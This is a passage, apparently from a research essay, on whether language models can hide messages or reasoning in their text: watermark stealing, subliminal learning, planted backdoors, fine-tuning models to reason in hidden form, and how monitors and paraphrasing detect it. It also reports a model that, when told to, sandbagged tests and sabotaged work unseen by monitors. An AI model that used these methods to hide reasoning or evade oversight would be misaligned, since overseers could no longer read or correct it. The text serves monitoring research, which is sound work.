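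Repetition may also explain why some teachers pass on a mark better than others. With a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the text-only radioactivity test found the mark in 1 percent of the students that Chang and colleagues trained on traces from their usual teacher, compared with 42 percent when the teacher was QwQ-32B and 64 percent when it was Llama-3.1-8B. They relate these differences to how often each student repeats the same three-token windows.

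The results of their basin test are harder to explain with a table, because the test doesn't check for exact repeats and it detected many students that the radioactivity test missed. But the test would run just as well with truly random functions in place of F_k. In that case, only windows that also occurred in the student's training traces could make a key's reference texts resemble the student's texts. So the signal must start from repeated windows, though training may spread its effects further. For example, if the key makes "therefore" more likely after several common phrases, the student might start using "therefore" more often everywhere. Chang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

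A student can go beyond memorised rows if the keyed pattern has some regularity. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Zhao and colleagues, for example, the reward depends on a simple linear rule, the inner product of the key and the text's gradient. Texts with similar gradients therefore get similar scores, and what the model learns from one text carries over to others. That helps explain why a mark trained on web pages also appeared in news articles. But a linear rule is hard to keep secret, because someone who had the original model and the scores of enough varied texts could solve for the key as a system of linear equations, with one equation per text. An observer normally sees only the texts, not their scores, but the gradients of marked texts still lean towards the key on average.

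### What an observer can learn from the same repetition

An observer can learn the pattern too. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) queried a watermarked model and compared how often tokens followed particular contexts in its answers and in ordinary text. From the differences, they estimated which tokens the key favoured, without recovering the key or using the detector. With less than $50 of queries at January 2024 prices, they could write new text that passed as watermarked more than 80 percent of the time. The schemes they imitated included one that was widely considered safe.

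Jovanović and colleagues got similar results when the ordinary text they used for comparison came from a different language model. An observer who lacks the original version of a fine-tuned model may therefore still manage to estimate its pattern, at least if the pattern is strong. Longer windows made the pattern harder to estimate, just as they make it harder for a student to learn. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) has since described a more flexible method for estimating such rules.

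These attacks worked on watermarks that the sampler added at full strength. A student's inherited pattern is usually much fainter, and then the key gives its holder a real advantage. In a simplified case, there are 10,000 different windows, each followed by a choice between two words that would be equally likely without the pattern, and the student picks the key's favoured word 52 percent of the time. The key-holder knows which words are favoured and can add up the evidence from every window. With one choice per window, the expected count of favoured words is 5,200, which is four standard deviations above the 5,000 expected by chance.

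An observer who doesn't know the favoured words can only check whether choices after the same window agree more often than chance. Two such choices agree with probability 0.52² + 0.48² = 0.5008, compared with 0.5 by chance. To reach four standard deviations, the observer needs to see each window about 36 times, which takes 360,000 choices.

So the observer needs 36 times as much text as the key-holder. This factor grows roughly with the square root of the number of windows. It doesn't depend on the length of the key, because the observer never tries to find the key. By contrast, with a 128-bit key and a secure function, an observer with a million times as much text would still learn nothing.

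A trainer could rely on this advantage if the observer saw only a limited amount of text. An accomplice could read the pattern, but it would be practically invisible to everyone else until someone collected enough traces to detect it. A provider that serves a model to millions of users can collect that many quickly.

### What fine-tuning learns most easily

*StegoBench* tested how well models learn to hide messages, not just marks, through supervised fine-tuning. It covers 18 methods of hiding text. Fine-tuning worked when a method could be reduced to local choices of tokens. Methods based on word choice gave the best results. Models got between 0.7 and 3.2 percent of the hidden bits wrong with one of these methods, and between 0.2 and 1.7 percent wrong with another. A four-digit door code takes 14 bits. If errors are independent, the whole code would arrive intact between 63 and 91 percent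 of the time with the first method and between 79 and 97 percent with the second, before any error correction.

Methods that required control over the text's structure or overall statistics were far less reliable, and some made training collapse. On the methods that models could learn, small and medium-sized models often did as well as larger ones.

The student may learn a rule about local word choices as a kind of table, because the rule applies in the same way thousands of times in the training text and the student sees each case often. The methods that best preserve a model's normal statistics have the strongest secrecy proofs, but they give a student the least to imitate. If a student can learn a payload from repeated local choices, anyone else who collects enough examples could learn to read it too. Encrypting the message before the model receives it would still protect the contents,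 but it wouldn't protect a secret the model finds in a user's prompt unless the model could encrypt that itself.

### Do shared starting weights act as a key?

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, seems to contradict the argument that a student can learn only from patterns visible in the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A researcher gives a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and has it answer unrelated questions. The researcher then fine-tunes a student model on the answers and asks it about cats. The student often shows the same preference, even when the answers are only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with computer code and reasoning traces.

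The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, and a short calculation suggests why. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights, where δ is a small change that gives the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, δ changes the model's outputs by about Jδ, where the matrix J gives the effect of each weight on each output. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one training step to match the teacher's outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The inner product of this step with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces one of the two J's, and the inner product can have either sign.

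*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a small "teacher" network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and has a second set of outputs that nobody trains. A student network with the same starting weights learns to copy only those untrained outputs, on images of pure noise. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits, though its training data contains no digits or labels.

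In these cases the starting weights do resemble a key. A student with the right weights can extract the preference for cats from numbers in which a human reader sees nothing about cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that teacher and student must share the internal structures that turn a bias into a change in the output, so that the student can recover the same bias from that change.

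However, a key should be useless if it is wrong, and different starting weights often still work. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave teachers a preference for an animal and trained students on number sequences that the teachers wrote. For each combination of models, they counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. These are the results for the small model Pythia-160M and its variants:

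| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Only a few percent of students would exceed every control by chance. In another model family, OLMo, students that shared only their starting weights with the teacher did no better than those that shared neither weights nor training data. Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its text, using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage.

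Tang and colleagues also compared snapshots of Pythia-160M from different stages of its original training. Numbers from a teacher based on the snapshot at 85,000 steps had more effect on later snapshots than on that snapshot itself. If the weights worked like a key, the numbers should have affected a student from the same snapshot most. The researchers predicted how much preference passed between two snapshots by multiplying a score for how well the teacher transmits by a score for how well the student absorbs, with a correction for how close the snapshots were. This accounted for about 95 to 98 percent of the variation in the Pythia models. The match between the two snapshots, which would matter for a key, added comparatively little.

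The signal is also not always well hidden. To find out what carried it, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then trained students on artificial sequences in which every number was drawn independently according to those frequencies. In Pythia models, these sequences still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the preference, so an observer could find much of the signal by counting numbers and comparing the counts with those from an unbiased teacher. In OLMo models, the sequences passed on only 5 to 36 percent. Cloud and colleagues and others had earlier found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect in larger models, so the signal in those models probably depends more on the order of the numbers. An observer who found unusual frequencies would still not know that they were related to an animal.

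Subliminal learning is consistent with the argument about pseudorandom functions because nothing in it is pseudorandom. The link between a trait and the numbers comes from the weights. A student with weights similar to the teacher's already has most of that link before training begins, so it doesn't have to learn a secret rule from samples.

In the thought experiment, a trainer could try to send a message this way. The accomplice would fine-tune a copy of the starting weights on the suspicious model's reasoning and see which trait appeared. With ten possible animals, the message would hold about 3.3 bits. Tang and colleagues used 10,000 number sequences to measure a teacher's frequencies, which suggests roughly how much text such a message might take. The starting weights of an open model are public, so an observer could fine-tune a copy too. Secret weights would offer more protection, but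 a student built from another model might still pick up the trait.

### Planting a pattern directly

Everything so far assumes that the model has to work out the pattern from examples or scores. A trainer who holds the key could instead write the pattern into the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can produce backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect. Its results cover classifiers, models that sort each input into one of two groups. A bank might use one to approve or reject loans. Someone with the backdoor key can flip the decision on any application by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

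The most general theorem covers any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key creates signatures and a public key checks them. The trainer adds a part to the network that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if so, overrides the classifier's decision. If one-way functions exist, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even if they can query both as often as they like. Seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help them make new ones. Someone who can inspect the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

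"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, in two special kinds of network, even an observer with all the weights and the training data can't detect a backdoor. One kind has a single hidden layer of cosine functions (a method called random Fourier features). The other has a single hidden layer of ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. In both, the hidden layer consists of random numbers that training never adjusts. The trainer replaces these numbers with others that look random but contain a hidden pattern, and otherwise follows the normal procedure exactly. Detecting the replacement in the cosine network would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard and use as the basis for encryption. For the ReLU network, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a weak, sparse signal in noisy data.

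Unlike the signature version, these hidden backdoors can leak their key. The key-holder activates a backdoor by adding the key to the input, so anyone who sees the input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting the original from the changed version.

Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can survive further training. They can convert any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically but that gradient descent leaves unchanged. This works for the signature backdoor, but they left open whether the backdoors hidden in random numbers can survive further training.

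Kaneko reports that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They showed that an observer with the weights can't feasibly trigger the resulting backdoor, but this doesn't imply that the observer can't detect it. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* adds new layers to an existing language model and trains them to hide messages in normal-looking output. The student in the PRF argument has no such training objective and learns only from samples of keyed text.

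The theorems by Goldwasser and colleagues don't settle whether a fine-tuned language model can write secretly keyed reasoning. Their strongest guarantee depends on a layer of random numbers that training doesn't change. A language model has many layers, and gradient descent adjusts nearly all of them. Fine-tuning also starts from existing weights, which an observer may have and could compare with the fine-tuned ones. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that a trainer who relied on poisoned training data would probably fail to make a backdoor undetectable, which is consistent with Kaneko's later theorem.

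A backdoor is also easier to hide than a keyed pattern. It can stay inactive on every input except those the key-holder has prepared, so a backdoored model can match the original everywhere else. In the thought experiment, nobody prepares the input. The pattern has to appear while the model reasons about ordinary questions, so the model's probabilities must differ from the original's on ordinary text.

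A planted pattern might be hard to detect for someone who sees only finished traces. If a trainer could build public-key encryption into the weights, even someone who inspected the weights could not read the messages. But an observer who had the original model could detect the changed probabilities by sampling repeatedly.

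## Can the hidden content be the reasoning itself?

Steganographic reasoning is more demanding than a watermark or a hidden message, because the model has to use what it has hidden. To track a ball under five cups while writing about the history of tea, it has to do four things at every swap:

1. read the ball's last position from the words it has already written
2. work out where the swap moves the ball
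3. hide the new position in the next words
4. make those words a sensible continuation of the essay

A model that hides a door code in an essay already has the value and only has to hide it while keeping the essay sensible. A model that reasons in a visible code such as ROT-13 has to read, compute and write in that code, but it has no essay to maintain. Schulz and colleagues found that models learn each skill readily but have great trouble combining them. They suspect that a single pass through the network, which produces one token, has too little capacity to read, compute, write and keep the essay sensible, though they did not design their experiments to test this.

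Errors also do more damage in hidden reasoning than in a hidden message. A wrong symbol in a message spoils only that symbol, and an error-correcting code can often repair it. In a chain of hidden notes, each note depends on the one before, so one error can spoil the notes that follow. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 24 steps without a mistake 79 percent of the time, and 100 steps only 37 percent.

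### How to tell whether a model uses its hidden notes

A text can contain a perfect hidden record of a computation even if the model didn't use the text to do the computation. The model may have worked out the values inside the network and then copied them into the text, in which case they are only a hidden message. This is plausible for simple tasks such as adding up a list of numbers, which a network can do in parallel without writing down any subtotals.

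One control is to make the model answer at once, with no written working. If it gets 60 percent of the answers right both that way and with hidden notes, the notes contributed nothing. A higher score with notes suggests the model uses them but doesn't prove it, because writing a long text also gives the network many more passes in which to compute. The hidden task must also be hard enough to leave room for improvement. The models that Schulz and colleagues prompted could almost solve the simplest task, following a single bit through ten changes, without writing anything.

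The other control is to corrupt one hidden note and see whether the error carries forward. Suppose the hidden task is to add up a list of numbers and record only the remainder of the running total after division by 3. After six numbers the remainder is 1, and the model has hidden a 1 in its text. A researcher changes the text to encode a 2, then lets the model continue. The next number is 2. If the model uses the hidden note, it adds 2 to 2 and hides a 1, the remainder of 4. If it has kept its own count inside the network, it adds 2 to the true remainder of 1 and hides a 0. A 2 would be the wrong answer in either case.

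The corruption test also has a weakness. The altered text differs from what the model would have written itself, so the test shows only whether the model follows the notes or its internal count when the two disagree. A model could normally rely on both.

### Prompting and reinforcement learning

Schulz and colleagues turned off the models' separate reasoning and had them hide the computation in their visible answers. Models have limited control over what they write in their reasoning traces, so a failure there could have come from poor control rather than an inability to reason in hidden form. The experiments therefore test whether a model can learn to compute in disguised text, but not whether it could do so in its actual chain of thought.

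The experiment compared three tasks. In the first, the model hid values that the prompt supplied. In the second, it computed the values itself and wrote them in an obvious code with no cover text. In the third, it computed the values and hid them in an ordinary answer to an unrelated question. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious the answers looked on a scale from 1 to 10.

Eight leading models first tried this with only a description of the hiding rule and some examples in the prompt. Several could hide a supplied message accurately and inconspicuously. When the models had to compute the values they hid, almost every attempt was either accurate or inconspicuous, but not both. They typically hid the first few computed values correctly and then did no better than chance, whereas they hid supplied values correctly almost to the end. On the ball-tracking task, no model gave more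 correct answers with hidden notes than when it answered immediately. Only GPT-5.5 improved when it could write its notes in the obvious code.

These results suggest that the models worked out a few steps internally, copied them into the text and never read them back. The same may explain the small gain from hidden notes that *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* reported when models tracked a binary variable through a few updates. After trying to replicate that result, Schulz and colleagues concluded that the gain probably did not come from steganographic reasoning. They know of no earlier work that demonstrated such reasoning.

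Reinforcement learning on a mid-sized model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gave similar results. The hidden task was to track one bit through five changes. The model learned to reason in the obvious code almost immediately and to hide supplied values within about 100 training steps. When it had to both compute and hide the values, it got only 69 percent of them right by step 760, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

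That 69 percent is no better than the 70 percent a model would average by always getting the first two values right and guessing the other three. The trained model's errors fit this pattern closely, with the first value correct and accuracy near chance from the third onwards. The model was under the same pressure to look innocent when it learned to hide supplied values, so that pressure doesn't explain the failure. Letting the model invent its own hiding rule didn't help.

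### Supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces occasionally, so a model might fail because it never produces the right behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning removes that obstacle by training the model on finished examples. It is also the obvious choice for the trainer in the thought experiment, who knows in advance what the text should contain.

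Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on two hidden tasks, keeping a running total of nine numbers (as a remainder after division by 3) and tracking a ball under five cups. Each task had its own hiding rule. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to hide 95 percent of the values correctly in new texts. For models that never reached 95 percent, it shows their final accuracy as a percentage. Guessing would give 33 percent for the running total and 20 percent for the ball.

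| Model | Total: hidden message | Total: hidden reasoning | Ball: hidden message | Ball: hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | 40% after 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | 39% after 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | 52% after 21,000 | 1,900 | 50% after 19,000 |
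| Inkling | 1,000 | 36% after 2,000 | – | – |

When models learned to reason in hidden form, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as they needed to hide a message. They learned to reason in the obvious code within 200 steps in every case. Five of the eleven attempts at hidden reasoning failed, but two of those (Qwen on the ball task and Inkling, the largest model) ended after about twice as many steps as the message had taken. Qwen needed 20 times as many for the running total, so these two attempts were too short to show whether longer training would work.

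The corruption test suggests that the successful models did use the hidden text. When Schulz and colleagues altered a hidden value beyond the first three or four, no model recovered the true sequence. Qwen and Inkling-Small carried the error into later values, as expected if they were calculating from the hidden text. Nemotron-3-Super and gpt-oss-120B produced values that fitted neither the true sequence nor the altered one. This shows that these two models' output depended on the hidden text, but it is weaker evidence that they were calculating from it. Schulz and colleagues call the overall evidence good but not conclusive.

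So a determined trainer can probably teach some models to disguise their reasoning, at least on the very small scale tested. Nine values with three possibilities each come to about 14 bits, roughly as much as a four-digit door code. A plan to deceive someone would need far more, and nobody could list its intermediate steps as neatly as those of a sum.

### An easier cover task

Models had much less trouble with one cover task, whose answers were repetitive and full of arbitrary choices. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got every hidden value right after about twenty training steps, even though the hidden task had nine steps instead of five. Fine-tuning on examples was also much faster than with the other cover tasks, though the models still learned to hide a message first.

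GPT-5.5 could do this with prompting alone, but none of the eight other models in that test could. It tracked a bit through 24 changes and hid every value correctly. Its final answer was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it had to answer immediately, which is no better than guessing.

Schulz and colleagues think the task was easier because the model could put its notes in places where any choice would fit the cover text. The model needs no effort to keep the text sensible there, so the problem becomes much like reasoning in an obvious code. They advise people who monitor AI agents to pay particular attention to arbitrary choices, which are common in the records of agents' work.

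In a variation relevant to unintended hidden reasoning, Schulz and colleagues described the hiding rule in the prompt but scored only the model's final answer to the hidden task. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at chance, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was answering every question correctly by step 30. By then it had also begun to hide correct intermediate values, although the scoring didn't reward this. The larger model learned on its own to write useful hidden notes, but the prompt had given it the code for hiding them.

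Ordinary training seems to produce milder changes. Penalising a model for using particular words in its reasoning can lead it to use others instead, but the reasoning stayed legible in the earlier work that Schulz and colleagues describe.

Most of the experiments made hidden reasoning easier than it would be in practice. The models had explicit instructions or finished examples, and the hidden tasks were simple, so their failure is good evidence that the ability is hard to acquire. But Schulz and colleagues give two reasons they might have underestimated models. There may be a hiding rule that works in any text and is as easy to learn as the one in the convenient task, although they consider this unlikely. They also tested the most capable models only by prompting, the weakest of the three methods, because they couldn't afford large training runs on them. This gap matters because, within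 each method, the more capable model was the one that learned to reason in hidden form.

### Where a key could enter

None of these experiments used a secret key. Schulz and colleagues told the models the hiding rule openly or had them make one up. Nobody seems to have published a study that trained a model to reason under a secret key, so what follows is an argument about how such a scheme could work.

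The trainer could keep the key outside the model, as in watermark distillation. That works for a mark or a message, but not for notes the model has to read at the next step. Public-key encryption doesn't solve this, since a model with only the public key couldn't decrypt its own notes.

The key could instead go in the prompt, so that an observer who had the model but not the prompt would lack the key. But the model would have to apply the key to every note, on top of the four jobs that most models already fail to combine, and a cryptographically strong function would be hard to compute inside the network. Someone would also have to supply the key with every question, which nobody does in the thought experiment, and anyone who kept a record of the prompts would have the key too.

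The only remaining option is that the weights contain a mechanism that can read the hidden content. Anyone who can run the model on text of their choice could then use that mechanism as a decoder.

Suppose the model has written an essay on tea while tracking a ball through twenty swaps. An observer could use this decoder by cutting the essay off after the seventh swap and making the model immediately name the cup that holds the ball. Repeating this after every other swap would recover the ball's whole route. But the model might be working out each answer from the list of swaps in the prompt. To check, the observer can attach the same essay to a different list. If the answer matches the original list instead of the new one, the model is getting it from the essay.

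Schulz and colleagues similarly relied on a copy of the model. When a model invented its own hiding rule, they had no program to decode the result, so they gave the text and the model's description of the rule to a fresh copy of the same model, which tried to read the values back. An observer wouldn't have the description, but a model that can reason in its code without a description in the prompt must also be able to read the code without one.

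This kind of decoding works only if the observer knows what to ask, which is easy for a ball under a cup and much harder for an unknown plan. The trainer might also teach the model to ignore notes that appear in an unfamiliar context, or to answer questions about them falsely. Someone who has the weights could then try to decode the notes from the network's internal activity instead. Many users can't insert text into a model's reasoning at all, because the provider's server rejects altered traces.

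If the trainer runs the model privately and publishes only its traces, the weights act as the key. Outsiders have no decoder, but the trainer has to keep billions of numbers secret instead of 128 bits. The protection also isn't cryptographic. As with Kaneko's backdoors, outsiders with enough traces paired with their meanings could presumably train their own decoder. If a receiver and a sentinel have equal access to the model, the steganographic gap should be close to zero.

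A key is more useful for protecting a separate message than for protecting the reasoning itself. The model could reason openly, or in a code of its own, and add to its trace a message that only the accomplice can decode. The model would never have to read that message back, so the key could stay outside the model. Anyone who could run the model might still uncover any reasoning it had disguised.

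### Are the underlying abilities growing?

Nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a model in public use. Schulz and colleagues give three possible explanations: training puts little direct pressure on what models write in their traces, models have too little control over their traces, and the ability is hard to learn. Their experiments support the third. The evidence for the second has weakened considerably during 2026.

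In March, researchers at OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, the models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. The research paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, adds that models follow such instructions better in their answers than in their reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to avoid the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics problem, it succeeded only 5 percent of the time.

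Larger models had somewhat more control in the March tests, and telling models that someone was monitoring them raised it slightly. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning on mathematics both lowered it, and the reinforcement learning cut one small open model's score by more than a factor of ten. Following an instruction to avoid a word is far easier than hiding a computation, so these low scores made steganographic reasoning in an actual chain of thought seem unlikely.

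Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model controlled its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. The news site Forkast reported scores of 60.9 percent for Astra and 16.1 percent for Sol. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that the company's internal monitors missed.

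OpenAI had seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning in Astra and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. How reassuring this is depends on how OpenAI looked, because well-disguised reasoning reads like ordinary text and a search for odd passages could miss it. A better test is whether the model can secretly solve tasks that it cannot solve without writing out its reasoning.

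Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. This seems to conflict with the March result, in which reinforcement learning reduced control. The March experiment followed one small model through training on mathematics alone, so it may be a poor guide to the more varied training of large models. The tasks a model trains on probably affect its control more than the use of reinforcement learning does.

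Pachocki and colleagues also measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. Models did better as their perplexity before fine-tuning fell, meaning that they predicted text better. Some changes to the network's design also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) likewise finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what its fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning. Developers work to lower perplexity, so they can expect this ability to keep growing. Pachocki and colleagues caution that a model's abilities to reason without writing and to control its trace are imperfect measures of how easily someone can monitor it, but they expect monitoring the chain of thought to become harder.

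The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, came to a similar conclusion in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

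According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, but they struggled to keep this up in traces tens of thousands of words long. A model that hid its reasoning in a long trace would also have to keep this up throughout, and would have to do more at each step than leave content out.

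If Schulz and colleagues are right that a single pass has too little room for all four jobs, steganographic reasoning should become easier to learn as models become able to do more in one pass. But such models also need hidden notes less often, because they could work out a short plan without writing anything down. The text would then contain nothing for a key to decode.

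## What can an observer who sees only the text find out?

Many observers never see a model's full reasoning. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described how OpenAI hid the reasoning tokens of its first reasoning model. Anthropic initially showed Claude's raw thinking, partly so that users could check its answers more easily, but users of its chat products now see summaries. Ronacher (2026) writes in *What is Reasoning* that a simple model presumably redacts and summarises the reasoning of closed models. Observers can read the reasoning traces of open-weight models, and Ronacher mentions a 2026 paper that showed how to extract traces from closed ones.

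Summaries discard the original wording of the reasoning traces, so an observer who finds no mark in a thousand summaries learns very little about whether the traces contain one. The methods below all require the traces themselves, and some also require a model that can read them.

### No certified sample of innocent reasoning

The usual way to detect hidden messages is to compare suspicious texts with ordinary ones. Cachin defines secrecy by such a comparison, and practical detectors learn the difference from samples of both. Someone looking for messages in photographs can take ordinary photographs for comparison, but Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody can collect ordinary reasoning traces without already knowing which traces contain no hidden messages. They add that normal reasoning varies a lot between models and training methods, so a sample from one model may not show what is normal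 for another.

An observer can look for a mark by checking how often a model's choices after the same window agree. A mark that favours one of two equally likely words 52 percent of the time raises the agreement rate only from 50 to 50.08 percent. If an unmarked model prefers "so" to "therefore" and picks it 60 percent of the time, two of its choices agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent. This harmless preference raises the rate 25 times as much as the mark does. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to know almost exactly how often an unmarked version of the model would write "so". More text from the suspicious model gives a better estimate of its habits but doesn't show where they came from.

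Some researchers avoid the comparison by asking another language model whether a trace looks suspicious or hard to read. Anwar and colleagues object that this works only if hidden content looks unusual. They argue that it can miss well-hidden content that looks entirely normal and flag odd text that is a harmless by-product of training.

### Strange words in o3's reasoning

The best-known examples of odd text in a model's reasoning come from OpenAI's o3. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues published traces in which o3 used words such as "disclaim", "vantage", "illusions" and "overshadows" where they made no apparent sense, sometimes repeating them ten times or more. The reasoning before and after these passages could be quite clear.

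*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible explanations, several of which could be true at once, and suggests evidence that would help tell them apart.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model has developed a more efficient language | Removing the words makes its answers much worse, and their frequencies follow the same statistical law as words in human languages |
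| Training accidentally rewarded a useless habit | Removing the words makes little or no difference |
| Filler helps the model break out of a repetitive line of thought | The words come in large chunks, and removing them does some harm |
| The model is hiding its thoughts | The words are more common when someone is likely to be checking |
| The language has drifted at random | Making the model write normally costs it nothing |
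| Two learned habits are in conflict | The words appear mostly on unusual questions |

Only the fourth explanation involves deliberate concealment, and 1a3orn considers it unlikely. On science questions, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as it appears in ordinary text. In alignment tests, where o3 had more reason to expect scrutiny, it used the word 6,943 times as often. This is some evidence against concealment, though a model with a well-established code might use it everywhere.

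Researchers also disagree about where the words came from. In the comments on *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, someone who helped study o3's traces attributes the repeated words almost entirely to safety training, which came after the training that made o3 good at reasoning. In this account, the earlier training shifted the meanings of words more gradually. Another commenter points out that no other developer's models, even more capable ones, write anything so strange, and suspects that o3's training process was poorly constrained.

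A shift in meaning is harder to notice than gibberish. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that as o3's training went on, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to whatever was monitoring or grading it. Its researchers found these terms only after extensive manual review, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" had been easy to spot. There was no key, and a patient reader could work out the meanings from context. But a judge that looks for strange text would flag the gibberish and probably miss the words from which the researchers learned more.

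Odd text can even come from a fault in the software that runs the model, which an observer could mistake for a code. Jose (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that several open models, including DeepSeek's R1, often mixed nonsense into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with a different hosting company in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28, the share of responses scoring 7 or higher fell from 20 percent to zero, and R1 gave slightly more correct answers. Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the original results, but still thought that other results in the paper suggested that models make some use of illegible reasoning.

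### Rewording the reasoning

If a model uses information hidden in its reasoning, destroying that information should make its answers worse. An observer can test this by having another model reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, then checking whether performance falls.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, studied rewording as a defence against hidden reasoning. They first showed that a model could learn to hide part of its reasoning, by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to convey one intermediate result through its choice of phrasing. This helped the model guess a user's political views and agree with them, which it did 80 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent when it answered directly. A control model that chose among the same phrasings at random did no better than one that answered directly, so the improvement came from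 the hidden result. But two of the six training runs failed, and the model had to hide only a single value, not a chain of steps.

To measure how much rewording removes, Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs that hid random messages in a model's answers. Some of the programs adapted watermarks for this purpose. GPT-3.5 Turbo then reworded each answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message. If a message has n bits and arrives intact a fraction f of the time, they estimate the capacity of this channel as

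C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

For example, a 30-bit message that gets through 5 percent of the time counts as about 1.2 bits. Rewording nearly always reduced the capacity to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per thousand characters. Before rewording, one model's answers contained more than 500 bits of entropy on average, so rewording left very little of the available room for hidden information.

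That was reassuring for the short answers of 2023, but less so for long reasoning traces. A trace of 20,000 words has about 120,000 characters. At 3 bits per thousand characters, it could hold about 360 bits if a sender found a way to combine the small amounts that survive in each part, and a four-digit door code needs only 14 bits. But Roger and Greenblatt's programs could do things that might be very difficult for a language model, such as computing a keyed function exactly.

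On general questions, rewording also reduced by 8 percent the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer, although it did little harm to mathematical explanations. The rewriter has to be a model that cannot read the hidden code, since otherwise it might preserve the message. In practice that means using a weaker model, which may also lose part of the legitimate reasoning.

### Training on reworded traces

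Rewording a model's reasoning while it is still working may also distract it with unfamiliar text. When Anthropic tried this in 2025 with an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on mathematics by 7 percent, even before any rewording.

Anthropic therefore reworded the traces used in training instead. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword 10,000 traces in which the model had correctly solved a math problem. It then fine-tuned one copy of the base model (the model before any training in reasoning) on the original traces and another on the reworded ones. If the original wording had carried useful hidden information, the second copy should have done worse.

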